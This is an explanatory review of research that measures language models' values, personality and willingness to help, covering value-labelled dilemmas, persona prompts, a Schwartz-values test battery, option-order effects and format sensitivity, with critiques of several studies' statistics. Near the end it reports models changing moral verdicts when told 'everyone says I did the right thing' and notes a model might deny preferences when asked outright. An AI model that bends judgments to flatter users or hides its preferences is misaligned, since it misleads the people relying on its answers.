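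They tested six models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, the 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, Claude 3 Haiku, and Mixtral-8x7B. GPT-4-turbo scored +9.4% on truthfulness and Mixtral −9.7%, a moderate difference despite the opposite signs. If truthfulness appears on only one side of each dilemma, GPT-4-turbo took the truthful side about 55% of the time and Mixtral about 45%.

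The labels are a bigger problem. In the dinner example, "care" refers to the friend's care in cooking, so a model that recommends eating gets credit for a value that the friend showed. The model might also recommend eating just to avoid an awkward evening. GPT-4 assigned the labels before the tested model answered, so the labels can't reflect that model's reasons.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) shows how loosely actions and values can be connected. It describes a search for everyday dilemmas whose two sides represent opposite values. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 examined 200 candidates and found a two-sided conflict in nearly all of them. But they placed the two sides at opposite ends of the same value scale in only 39, and 18 of those passed the remaining checks. For each of the 18, GPT-5.5 then argued for each action from each value. Some of these arguments may be strained, since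 the model had to argue from a value that would ordinarily favour the other action. But if a reader can accept them, the recommendation alone doesn't reveal which value it was based on.

A value's score also depends on which values it is weighed against. Suppose ambition usually appears in dilemmas about breaking a promise to one's family. A model that always keeps promises will score low on ambition, even if it would encourage ambitions that hurt nobody. Chiu and colleagues divide by the number of times a value appears, which corrects for its frequency but not for the values it is weighed against. This could partly explain why all six models scored below zero on ambition.

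Small numbers add to the problem when Chiu and colleagues compare models with their developers' stated principles. They report that GPT-4-turbo favoured transparency over privacy, contrary to OpenAI's principle of protecting privacy. The weighted totals were 7.5 for transparency and related values and 6.0 for privacy and confidentiality, so a couple of different choices could have reversed the result. GPT-4-turbo's choices moved towards privacy whether an added system prompt told it to favour privacy or disclosure. Chiu and colleagues conclude that users can't steer such preferences effectively with system prompts, though they tested only one model.

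GPT-4 wrote the dilemmas, so they may also reflect how it portrays everyday life. Chiu and colleagues compared them with 30 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They took the three closest dilemmas for each post and judged about half of the pairs to be similar. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) avoids this problem by giving GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash dilemmas that people posted on Reddit. However, GPT-4o supplied the values behind each option, 2,288 in all, so linking actions to values still depends on a model's interpretation.

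The *DailyDilemmas* scores describe models from 2023 and 2024 and may not hold for newer ones. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) covers some later models, and classifies the values in alternatives that people and models proposed beyond a dilemma's two original options. Justice was the most common value, or tied for most common, for people, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Truthfulness accounted for 11.3% of the values for people, 6.7% for GPT-5 and 14.7% for Claude 4.5. If there were about 150 alternatives for each, which would fit these percentages, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 differ by only 12 alternatives. These figures measure which values appear in proposed solutions, so they can't be compared directly with the *DailyDilemmas* scores, which measure choices.

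### Six options for a police officer

A scenario with two actions can test only one trait at a time. Yost and colleagues instead offered six actions, one for each trait in the HEXACO model, which adds honesty-humility to traits similar to the Big Five. Psychologists wrote 20 situations that a police officer might face and six reasonable responses to each. A language model then produced variations by changing details such as the urgency, the threat and the time of day.

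The experts noticed that some responses fitted several traits, which Yost and colleagues call "trait bleed". For example, an officer who patiently explains a rule could be showing agreeableness or conscientiousness. A judge model scored each response from 1 to 5 on how well it fitted its intended trait, and GPT-4.1 rewrote any that scored below 5. A psychologist and a patrol officer later gave 30 of the finished scenarios high marks for trait fit, but rated their realism lower, at 3.83 out of 5 on average. A GPT judge gave realism 5.00 and a Claude judge gave it 4.10, so models seem to be a poor substitute for experts in judging realism.

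This test also differs in the extent of human checking from TRAIT, a personality test set that Lee and colleagues built for language models in 2025. According to Yost and colleagues, TRAIT drew its situations from knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts) and relied entirely on language models for validation. STAR falls between the two, because a model wrote its scenarios but people without special expertise checked every one.

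Removing trait bleed makes the scoring clearer but doesn't make the trait scores independent, because a model that picks the conscientious response can't also pick the agreeable one. A low agreeableness score may therefore mean only that another response was usually better. In STAR, by contrast, recommending the empathetic action doesn't lower a model's assertiveness score, because assertiveness is tested in separate scenarios.

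Yost and colleagues focused on Gemma-3-4b-Instruct, a small open model, and had it play many different police officers. Its choices were almost identical when they repeated the test. But the scenario accounted for 38.9% of the variation in its choices, and the average effect of the persona for only 3.8%. Knowing which officer the model is playing therefore helps little in predicting what it will do in a new situation. Yost and colleagues suggest that most of the remaining 57.3% is probably not random and might come from personas responding differently to different scenarios. Such a pattern would be repeatable without being a general trait such as agreeableness.

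They also argue that scenarios measure behaviour better than questionnaires do. Agreeableness scores from the scenarios correlated at 0.70 with results on EmoBench, a test of emotional intelligence, while those from a HEXACO questionnaire correlated at 0.51. The higher correlation is encouraging, but the persona prompts could have influenced both scores, as they could in the earlier comparisons of personality scores with social media posts and donations. EmoBench also measures how well a model handles emotional questions, not whether it acts agreeably.

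### Willingness to help, from 1 to 7

Some studies describe a situation but leave out the choice. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities*, asked models to rate how willing they would be to help in six situations:

- volunteering at a community centre
- taking a homeless person to a shelter
- donating to children's education
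- helping with someone's difficult project
- sorting and carrying recycling
- lending out a treasured possession, such as a camera

The scale runs from 1 to 7. Each situation mentions a downside, such as lost time or the risk of damage, but a model can rate every situation 7 without giving anything up. The test is therefore a self-report inventory with more detailed items, and lacks the conflict between two actions that STAR and *DailyDilemmas* rely on.

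The average ratings were 4.88 for GPT-3.5, 4.13 for GPT-4o, 4.11 for Qwen-2.5, 3.86 for DeepSeek-V3 and 3.76 for Llama 3, compared with 4.23 for 104 people. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 were below the scale's midpoint of 4, although Zhou and colleagues say that every model exceeded it. GPT-4o's averages for the six situations correlated with people's at 0.955, so it was more willing in roughly the same situations as people were, though six is a small number of averages to correlate. GPT-3.5's correlation was 0.923, even though its self-ratings were well above people's overall.

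The models gave these ratings while playing assigned characters, so the ratings don't describe the models' defaults. *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, gives the prompts. Each model answered as 104 imaginary people, whose profiles stated their income, personality scores and altruism, or tendency to help others without reward. In one example, GPT-4o rated its willingness to donate at 7 as a wealthy, altruistic doctor and at 2 as a poorly paid civil servant with a low altruism score, which it mentioned in explaining the second rating. Zhou and colleagues found that the altruism score was the strongest influence on GPT-4o's ratings, as it was on people's. But the people's scores came from their own answers, while GPT-4o was given its scores, so its result shows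 mainly that it followed the profile.

The study then introduced unfair policies. In one, an organisation required everyone to donate 1,000 yuan, although the imaginary person earned far less than the others. In another, the imaginary person and someone else both volunteered, but only the other person received the promised payment. In DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, the forced donation reduced willingness to donate by 19% to 23%, and the missing payment reduced willingness to volunteer by 25% to 32%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that unfair recognition affects the models more than unfair burdens do. But one policy forced people to donate money and the other broke a promise to pay a volunteer, so these differences might also explain the gap. Testing both kinds of unfairness on the same activity would support the comparison better.

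Finally, Zhou and colleagues connected 104 copies of GPT-4o, each with its own profile, in a simulated social network. One-fifth began with an experience of unfair treatment. Over 30 rounds, perceived unfairness spread through the network and willingness to help declined, which they describe as social contagion. This is less surprising given that the message passed between the imaginary people said that close teammates had been treated unfairly and had refused to help again. Testing a message that reported only the unfair treatment would show whether GPT-4o becomes less willing to help without an example of refusal to follow.

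## What does a combined battery measure?

Researchers can combine questionnaires and money games in a test battery, a set of separate tests given to the same model. A questionnaire can cover many topics, but a respondent gives up nothing by answering generously. In a money game, generosity costs money, but the game covers only one decision. Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, assembled a battery that covers helpfulness, charity, personality and everyday behaviour. They gave it to seven open models: Flan-T5-XXL, Mixtral-8x7B, two sizes of Llama 3, two sizes of GPT-OSS and Qwen3-235B. They told each model what to value, then checked whether its answers changed in the same way that answers differ between people with different values. They were not trying to find out which model is the most generous.

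### Ten values in a circle

The battery relies on a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. A value therefore differs from a disposition, because someone can hold a value without often acting on it. Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, arranges ten values in a circle:

- universalism: the welfare of all people and of nature
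- benevolence: the welfare of the people one is close to
- tradition: respect for the customs of one's culture or religion
- conformity: restraint of impulses that might upset others or break social norms
- security: safety and stability
- power: status, and control over people and resources
- achievement: personal success through demonstrated competence
- hedonism: pleasure
- stimulation: excitement and novelty
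- self-direction: independent thought and action, which is next to universalism and closes the circle

Neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle have compatible goals, while opposite values conflict. Achievement often helps someone pursue power, but pursuing power may require neglecting other people's welfare. Schwartz summarises the circle with two dimensions. One sets self-enhancement (power and achievement) against self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence). The other sets openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) against conservation (security, conformity and tradition). Hedonism has elements of both openness and self-enhancement. Schwartz found evidence for this structure in samples from 67 nations, and *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) cites supporting findings from 82 countries.

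The circle also predicts how values relate to behaviour. Suppose voting for a left-wing party correlates most positively with universalism and most negatively with security. The correlations should then fall steadily from universalism to security in both directions around the circle. A researcher who knows the highest and lowest of the ten correlations can therefore use the theory to predict the approximate order of the rest.

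### Six instruments, one costly choice

The first instrument in the battery measures values, and Yehudai and colleagues treat the other five as measures of behaviour.

| Instrument | Length | Scale | What the respondent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait Values Questionnaire | 40 items | 1 to 6 | How similar the respondent is to a described person, such as one who finds it important to look after those close to them |
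| Donation Causes | 9 items | 1 to 6 | How likely the respondent is to donate to a type of cause, such as animal welfare or sports clubs |
| Prosocialness Scale | 16 items | 1 to 5 | How often a statement is true, such as "I easily lend money or other things" |
| Paired Charity Game | 1 decision, asked twice | 1 to 7, then a final choice | Whether to keep 15 Israeli shekels or contribute them |
| Big Five Inventory-2 (BFI-2) | 60 items | 1 to 5 | Whether a self-description fits, such as being outgoing |
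| Everyday Behavior Questionnaire | 85 items | 0 to 4 | How often the respondent did something in the past year, given the opportunities |

Only the Paired Charity Game includes a choice with a stated cost. A player who contributes loses 15 shekels (about $3.50), an anonymous partner gains 15, and another 15 go to a charity the player chooses. If the partner has the same choice and both contribute, each ends up with 15 shekels and charity receives 30. A player might therefore contribute to help the partner or the charity, or in the hope that the partner will do the same. That last motive doesn't apply in the dictator game, because the giver can expect nothing back.

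*To compete or to cooperate?* (Sagiv, Sverdlik and Schwarz, 2011) introduced the game to study how values affect the way people see such a choice. People who valued universalism and benevolence tended to contribute more, and those who valued power, achievement and hedonism less. Personality traits did not predict how much they contributed.

The other four behaviour tests consist only of ratings. The Prosocialness Scale is especially easy to score well on because all 16 statements describe a helpful or sympathetic person, with no reversed items to offset a tendency to agree. Four of the statements concern feelings, such as "I intensely feel what others feel", so the scale doesn't measure only behaviour.

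The Everyday Behavior Questionnaire has a different problem, because it asks about the past year and a language model has to invent one for the person it is playing. People's memories are unreliable too, but researchers can check them against another source, which they can't do for an invented year. In *Value tradeoffs propel and inhibit behavior* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2017), 1,857 people rated a partner's behaviour as well as their own. *Measuring Prosocial Behaviors* (Luengo Kanacri, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2021) cites a correlation of 0.50 between self-ratings and ratings by others on the Prosocialness Scale.

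### Telling the model what to value

Yehudai and colleagues assigned values with a type of persona prompt they call value-prompting. Each of the ten prompts asks the model to imagine being a person who cares greatly about one of Schwartz's values, then describes that value. The description of power, "You value social status and prestige, and control or dominance over people and resources," is almost word for word Schwartz's definition.

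They first tried the prompts on yes-or-no statements from Perez and colleagues' model-written evaluations, with 50 for each trait or opinion. The models' patterns of agreement matched the theory's two dimensions. In Qwen3-235B, for example, the pattern under conservation prompts correlated negatively with that under openness prompts. Conservation and self-enhancement prompts also led models to agree more with politically conservative statements, as studies of people would suggest. The expected patterns were less consistent when the prompt named a value without describing it, so the descriptions must contribute to the effect.

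Yehudai and colleagues ran each prompt in the battery 100 times at temperature 0.7. This produced answers from ten kinds of imaginary people, each devoted to a single value. Real populations are more mixed, so they took the frequencies of different values from *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* (Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke, 2020), which used data from the European Social Survey. About 53% of people have no single dominant value.

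Yehudai and colleagues tried several ways of representing the 53% of people without a dominant value. Suppose, for illustration, that benevolence is the dominant value for 6% of people. If the researchers leave out the 53%, benevolence-prompted answers make up 12.8% of the simulated population (6/47). If they divide the 53% equally among the ten values, the share is 11.3% (6 + 5.3). If they fill the 53% with answers from the model without a value prompt, the share stays at 6%. For comparison, they also tested a population with 10% for every value, and another that gave more weight to the prompts under which the model's answers best matched the human value structure.

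### Did the circle reappear?

To see whether the models reproduced Schwartz's circle, Yehudai and colleagues correlated the scores for each pair of values on the Portrait Values Questionnaire. They then used multidimensional scaling to turn the correlations into a flat map where closely related values are near each other. They shifted, rotated and resized this map to fit a human one as closely as possible, and measured the remaining mismatch, d, from 0 to 1. The score is 1 − d, and even two unrelated maps would score above zero because the procedure finds the best fit between them.

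The seven models' scores, multiplied by 100, averaged 79.4 when every value had equal weight. The best of the five methods used the model without a value prompt to represent people with no dominant value, and its average was 82.8. With this method, scores ranged from 76.8 for GPT-OSS-20B to 88.4 for Llama-3-70B.

The prompts alone don't explain this result. If a model raised its rating only for the value named in each prompt and left the other nine unchanged, then with equal weights every pair of values would have the same slightly negative correlation (−1/9, or about −0.11), and there would be no circle. To produce a circle, a model told to value power must also rate achievement fairly high and universalism low, although the power prompt mentions neither. The model must therefore have learned something about which values go together, perhaps from how people write about themselves or from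 the many published descriptions of Schwartz's theory.

### A correlation of correlations

The main question is whether prompted values relate to behaviour as values do in people. For each test, Yehudai and colleagues calculated how strongly each of the ten values correlated with each behaviour in the simulated population. They then took the corresponding correlations from human studies and correlated the two lists. An invented example with four values and one behaviour shows how this works.

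| Value | Correlation with giving in people | Correlation with giving in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Universalism | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Achievement | −0.20 | −0.80 |
| Power | −0.30 | −0.70 |

Both columns average zero, which simplifies the calculation. Multiplying the two numbers in each row and adding up the products gives 0.18 + 0.18 + 0.16 + 0.21 = 0.73. The squares in the human column add up to 0.26, and those in the model's column to 2.30. The score is therefore

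0.73 / √(0.26 × 2.30) = 0.94.

This is close to a perfect match, but the model differs from people in two ways. Its values are on average three times as strongly related to giving, and universalism ranks above benevolence, while in people benevolence ranks higher. The score doesn't reflect the first difference at all, because multiplying every correlation in one column by the same number leaves it unchanged, and it barely reflects the second. The score also doesn't depend on how much the model gives, since adding one point on the seven-point scale to its contribution in every run would leave all its correlations the same.

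A model with a very crude idea of human values can also score well. If it gave the two caring values a correlation of 0.5 each and the two self-interested ones −0.5 each, it would score 0.98, higher than the model in the table. The same could happen with ten values, because neighbouring values on the circle have similar correlations with behaviour. A high score may therefore require little more than identifying which side of the circle correlates positively with the behaviour.

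### Results for seven models

The scores below, again multiplied by 100, are from the population in which the model without a value prompt represented people with no dominant value.

| Model | Charity game | Everyday behaviour | Big Five | Donation causes | Prosocialness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XXL | 79.7 | 72.0 | 65.6 | 43.2 | 45.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 59.6 | 60.1 | 64.9 | 36.9 | 35.9 |
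| Llama-3-8B | 59.4 | 74.4 | 54.9 | 44.3 | −4.1 |
| Llama-3-70B | 87.9 | 72.2 | 63.3 | 47.6 | 43.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.1 | 72.0 | 67.3 | 45.8 | 48.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9 | 78.4 | 70.6 | 48.8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.1 | 78.5 | 64.2 | 49.8 | 60.4 |
| **Average** | 77.7 | 72.5 | 64.4 | 45.2 | 39.1 |

Almost all the scores are positive, so the prompts generally moved values and behaviour together in a direction resembling the human pattern. The charity game has the highest average, which is encouraging because it is the only test with a cost. The Prosocialness Scale has the lowest, partly because of Llama-3-8B. Without that model, its average would be 46.3, about the same as for donation causes.

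Llama-3-8B's score on prosocialness was also close to zero (1.0) when every value had equal weight, so the result doesn't depend on how Yehudai and colleagues built the population. The model didn't ignore the prompts altogether, since it scored 74.4 on everyday behaviour. Post-training may have made it call itself helpful whatever value it was told to hold, leaving little real variation to correlate with anything. The score alone can't confirm this, because a model whose self-ratings varied widely but in the wrong pattern could also score zero. The average self-rating under each of the ten prompts would distinguish the two explanations.

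The ranking of the models is less secure than the table suggests. Qwen3-235B has the highest average across the five tests, at 68.0, but a second table, which compares different kinds of prompt, gives 56.4 for what appears to be the same condition. The lower average would move it from first place to fifth, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Llama-3-8B's averages also differ between the tables, by about five points, and the other models' differ by less than one.

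### How much data is behind each score?

The scores for different tests are based on very different amounts of data. The Everyday Behavior Questionnaire covers 19 kinds of behaviour, so its score comes from comparing 190 correlations (ten values times 19 behaviours). The human figures come from 1,857 people in four countries. The Prosocialness Scale produces a single score, so its comparison uses only ten correlations, and one or two misplaced values can change the result considerably.

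The charity game, which has the highest average in the battery, also has the weakest human benchmark, because there are few correlations to compare and the human ones come from just 46 Israeli business students. With a sample that small, an observed correlation of 0.30 between a value and giving has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.54. A model could match the true human pattern and score badly, or miss it and score well, because the students' correlations were off by chance.

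The everyday behaviour score has better data behind it, but a high score is also easier to achieve. Psychologists designed the questionnaire to match a later version of Schwartz's theory with 19 values, and each group of items describes actions that express one value. A model told to value tradition only has to report that it often does traditional things. This checks that the model applies the value consistently, but it is much less demanding than predicting something the theory wasn't built around.

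Yehudai and colleagues report that all the scores except Llama-3-8B's on prosocialness are statistically significant at the 1% level. They bootstrapped each score by drawing 500 samples from the simulated population, calculating the score, and repeating this 100 times. They then used a t-test to check whether the average of the 100 scores differed from zero. This method makes significance easy to reach because it treats each of the 100 scores as a separate observation.

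But the 100 scores all come from the same model answers and the same human correlations. If they averaged 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.10, most would lie between −0.15 and 0.25, so the true score could easily be zero. The t-test would divide the average by 0.10/√100 and get a t of 5, which looks like very strong evidence of a nonzero score. With 10,000 repetitions, t would be about 50 without any new data.

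An ordinary significance test on ten pairs of correlations requires a score of about 63 to reach the 5% level, and none of the seven prosocialness scores meets that threshold. Even this test is too lenient here, because it assumes that the ten values are unrelated. Some of the prosocialness results may still be real, since six of the seven models' scores are in the same direction, but the published significance levels greatly overstate the evidence.

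Differences between the human and model tests could also have lowered some scores. *Personal values and choice of charitable cause* (Sneddon, Evers and Lee, 2020), the source of the human donation data, used best-worst scaling, in which people pick the most and least important options from a set. The models rated each item separately, so they never had to choose between items. The human Big Five data come from a 2002 study of 246 psychology students, which predates the BFI-2 by 15 years. Each test also has its own human sample, from Italian young adults to Australian donors, so no group of people took the whole battery.

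### What the prompt contributes

As in Abdulhai and colleagues' charity experiment, the prompt affects both the values and the behaviour. This matters even more here because Yehudai and colleagues gave each model the value questionnaire and the behaviour tests independently. A model's value ratings are connected to its decision in the charity game only by the prompt that produced both, whereas in people the link comes from values they already hold.

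Sagiv and colleagues found some evidence that people's values cause their choices. In a second game, values had a stronger effect when the researchers first had participants think about them. This resembles value-prompting, but those participants were thinking about their own values. Yehudai and colleagues assigned the values, and could assign the same model power in one run and benevolence in the next.

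Some prompts also come close to giving the answers. The universalism prompt mentions environmental protection and the tradition prompt mentions religion and being devout, while the donation causes include environmental and religious organisations. The benevolence prompt mentions being helpful, and the Prosocialness Scale includes "I try to help others". A model could link the prompts to the answers by matching words, without any broader understanding of how a person with that value behaves.

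This overlap doesn't guarantee a high score, though. Donation causes and prosocialness have some of the clearest overlaps but the two lowest averages. People who care about nature may still give most of their money to a local school because their children go there. A model told only that it values environmental protection has no such reason to give elsewhere, so its answers may follow the prompt more closely than a person's behaviour follows their values.

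Yehudai and colleagues also ran a version that partly removes the problem of shared wording. Instead of a description of the value, they gave the model a Portrait Values Questionnaire that a value-prompted model had already filled in, and it had to work out from the ratings what kind of person to play. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 67.6 across the behaviour tests this way, slightly above its 65.6 from the description. Llama-3-70B and GPT-OSS-20B also scored above 60. These three models can evidently do more than repeat words from a value description, although they still learn whom to imitate from the completed questionnaire.

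The other models did worse with only the questionnaire, and three of them scored below 20. Yehudai and colleagues conclude that stronger models are better at using implicit information about values. But Qwen3-235B, by far the largest model in the study, had the lowest score, at 16.8. The ability seems to vary between model families in a way that size doesn't explain.

### Simulated people and the model's own defaults

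The study reasonably supports using value prompts in exploratory simulations. Given only a short description, most of the models produced a recognisable circle of values and a roughly human pattern of who helps, gives or follows tradition. A psychologist could use such a simulation to try out a questionnaire or look for relationships worth testing on people. Yehudai and colleagues propose a similar use, which they call a "computational sandbox".

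It gives much less support for using the simulation to estimate how many people would donate, or how strongly their values affect the decision, because the scores don't depend on either. Matching the human mix of values also had limited benefit. It improved the circle, but the average score on the behaviour tests was 59.8 with the mix used in the table and 61.1 with equal weights. Every human result in the comparison was already published, so some of these relationships may have been described in the models' training data. A stronger test would have the models predict relationships that nobody has yet measured, then measure them in people.

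The scores provide almost no evidence about a model's defaults. If GPT-OSS-120B keeps its 15 shekels after being told to value power, it has followed the prompt, and it might well contribute them without that instruction. Answers without a value prompt made up 53% of one simulated population, but the published scores mix them with answers from the ten value prompts. Readers would need to see the answers without a value prompt separately to learn how often each model contributes by default and how it rates the 16 prosocialness statements.

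Yehudai and colleagues say they set out to test whether they could control a model's values. They don't claim to have measured its defaults, and they make no claim about its internal psychology. They also acknowledge that another theory of values, different prompt wording or human samples from other cultures might change the results.

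## How much of an answer comes from the way the question is put?

Suppose a model choosing between charities X and Y picks X 90% of the time when X comes first and 40% when X comes second. The charities are the same in both versions, so this is an option-order effect, a change in the answer caused by the position or label of an option. Researchers usually ask in both orders and average the results, which gives 65% here.

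They can also separate content from position by using log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 90% has log-odds of 2.197, and 40% has log-odds of −0.405. If the content of X contributes an amount c in both versions, and coming first adds p while coming second subtracts it, then

c + p = 2.197 and c − p = −0.405.

The solution is c = 0.90 and p = 1.30, so position affects this model more than content does, which is not apparent from the 65% average alone. If position had no effect, log-odds of 0.90 would mean choosing X 71% of the time, so averaging the two orders does not quite recover the preference based on content alone. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), a study of AI shopping agents, gives the same caution about its own averages.

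### Position or label?

In most tests the first option is also labelled A, so swapping the charities can't separate a preference for first place from a preference for the letter. Separating them requires a version that lists B first or uses different labels. Earlier researchers disagree about which matters more. According to *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), Zheng and colleagues traced the effect to the letters, while Pezeshkpour and Hruschka attributed it to position in cases where the model is unsure between its top answers. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, concludes that the direction of the bias is disputed, but not its size. It recommends reordering the options as the only workable remedy when researchers see only the text of an answer, because telling the model that the order is random doesn't eliminate the bias.

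The effect of option order can reverse within one model. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that order had little influence on most models, but GPT-5 mini favoured the first option by 15.8 percentage points in one question format and the last by 23.3 points in a yes-or-no format. A correction estimated in one format may therefore increase the bias in another.

Position also matters most when the options are close, as Buchanan and Foster found with portfolios. The shopping agents chose the first product in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when little else favoured either product. When two products differed only in position, every model chose the first almost every time. The price difference needed to offset this preference varied widely between models. It was 3.2% or less for the price-sensitive models, 14% for GPT-4o mini and more than 80% for Llama-3.1-8B.

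Balancing the order spreads a position effect evenly over the options but doesn't remove it from individual answers. *CCD-Bench* (2025) had 17 models choose among ten responses, each typical of a different cultural region, and rotated the positions. It describes the remaining bias as negligible, but two regions' responses were in first place more than 15% of the times they were chosen, compared with the 10% expected without position bias. The Korean study asked questions about social stereotypes and rotated the three possible answers, one of which was "unknown". Any single order would have given nearly the right overall rate of "unknown" answers, but on 7.8% of the questions the model switched between "unknown" and a substantive answer when only the order changed.

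### Does always answering "A" mean that a model is indifferent?

A model that always answers "A" picks X whenever X comes first and never when X comes second, so it averages 50% across the two orders, as does a model that answers at random. Researchers have to look at each order separately to tell these models apart, and they disagree about what the first model's answers mean.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that always choosing the same letter is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 imaginary outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which the model would prefer. They asked in both orders, combined the answers and fitted a random-utility model, as researchers do with lotteries. In their version, the utility of each outcome varies around a mean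 μ with standard deviation σ, and

P(x over y) = Φ[(μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose x has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and y has a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The square root is then 1, and the model chooses x with probability Φ(0.5), or 69%.

Mazeika and colleagues tested how well the fitted utilities predicted comparisons they had held back. The predictions were more accurate for larger models, and the largest had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. The researchers take this as evidence of coherent values.

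In one example, GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car and answered "A" whichever option was listed first. When the researchers raised the sum to $10,000, it took the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it took the car. Across a wide range of models, utilities predicted choices better when the researchers combined both orders.

Neither piece of evidence shows that "A" expresses indifference. A model with a constant pull towards A would choose by position whenever the difference in content was smaller than that pull, which would produce the same answers about the car. Combining the orders should also improve the utility formula's predictions whatever causes the effect, because the formula has no term for position. Which explanation is right matters when the pull is strong. GPT-4o's answers place the value of the car only between $1,000 and $10,000. A model that mildly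 preferred the car to $3,000 could give the same answers, and averaging the two orders would record its preference as 50%.

Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, found cases that indifference doesn't explain well. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas in Korean and collected 20 answers with the options in each order. A dilemma counts as position-locked if the same letter wins a majority in both orders. Random answers would lock about 34% of dilemmas. They also scored how firmly each model takes sides, from 0 to 1, by averaging the distance between its choice rate and 50% over all dilemmas and doubling the result.

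| Model and how the researchers reached it | Position-locked dilemmas | Firmness of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, subscription client | 61% | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, direct connection | 39% | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning enabled | 22% | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, client with a limited token budget | 100% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning enabled | 22% | 0.63 |

With reasoning enabled, DeepSeek-V4-Flash took sides about as firmly as Opus did, though the 0.06 alone would suggest that it has almost no preferences about these dilemmas. For Opus, the main change came from the software, since reasoning was off in both of the first two rows. Even with reasoning enabled, Opus used it on only 127 of 720 prompts. The system prompt added by the subscription client is a plausible cause of the main change, but Won and colleagues couldn't inspect it.

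They don't claim that any row gives a model's true values. Their results make it hard to treat a locked answer from either of these two models as indifference, because the same model favours one option when asked another way. They didn't test GPT-4o, so its answers about the car could still reflect indifference.

### When the format matters more than the country

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that much of what surveys report as a model's cultural outlook comes from the format of the questions. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had also answered on a four-point scale. They then reversed the order of the scale, or asked for an answer's number instead of its wording.

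The format changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 with answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This is striking partly because the countries differ so little. A shift of 0.114 is about a third of a step on the four-point scale, equivalent to moving one step in the same direction on a third of the questions.

Khan and colleagues also tested preferences less directly. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in contrasting cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models rated 600 pairs. Changing the number of points on the rating scale had small effects, from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking for reasons before the rating had an effect of 0.77 on preferences between long-term and short-term orientation, but only 0.015 on attitudes to hierarchy. Khan and colleagues call all these changes non-semantic. That label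 fits reversing a scale, but asking for reasons gives the model more text to base its rating on, so the rating could reasonably change.

When the models were prompted to answer as people from a particular country, their answers still differed from people's answers 6.14 times as much as countries' answers differed from each other. An automatically optimised prompt reduced this ratio to 1.94, so the apparent failure to imitate people also depended heavily on the prompt.

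These findings seem to contradict the robustness checks in *Utility Engineering*. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded the request and replaced the option labels A and B with others such as "Red" and "Blue". The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini correlated strongly across these versions.

Both sets of results can be right, because two wordings can give highly correlated utilities across a wide range of outcomes and still put similar outcomes in a different order. Suppose utilities have a standard deviation of 1 and each wording adds independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. The correlation between two wordings would be 0.96. But if two outcomes differ by only 0.1, the model would rank them the wrong way round about 36% of the time under a given wording. A model could reliably prefer saving a child to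 receiving a parrot and still have no reliable ranking of similar outcomes.

Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and call such differences deeply ingrained biases. To get this figure, they fitted the curve a ln N + b to the utility of saving N lives in each country. If a is the same for both countries, a ratio of ten to one means that their values of b differ by 2.3a. Halving that difference would reduce the ratio to about three to one, so modest changes in utility can produce very different ratios.

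Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on two rating scales. It favoured some countries over others on the scale without a neutral midpoint, but chose "no preference" every time on the scale with one. They conclude that the format largely constructs the preferences, though they accept that some preferences may be stable and say they have not shown survey methods to be fundamentally invalid. The neutral answers alone can't rule out a bias, since Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model might deny such preferences if asked outright. But Mazeika and colleagues kept the choice between two options in all their robustness checks, so they never tested whether the ranking of countries would hold in a different response format. Their evidence is much better for broad preferences than for the rate at which a model trades lives in one country against lives in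 another.

### Rewording a story or changing the instructions

Longer questions give researchers more wording to vary. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B who was at fault in 2,939 personal disputes posted on Reddit. They then changed the story or the instructions and counted how often the verdict changed.

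| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Small edits, such as a different location | 7.5% |
| Cues such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
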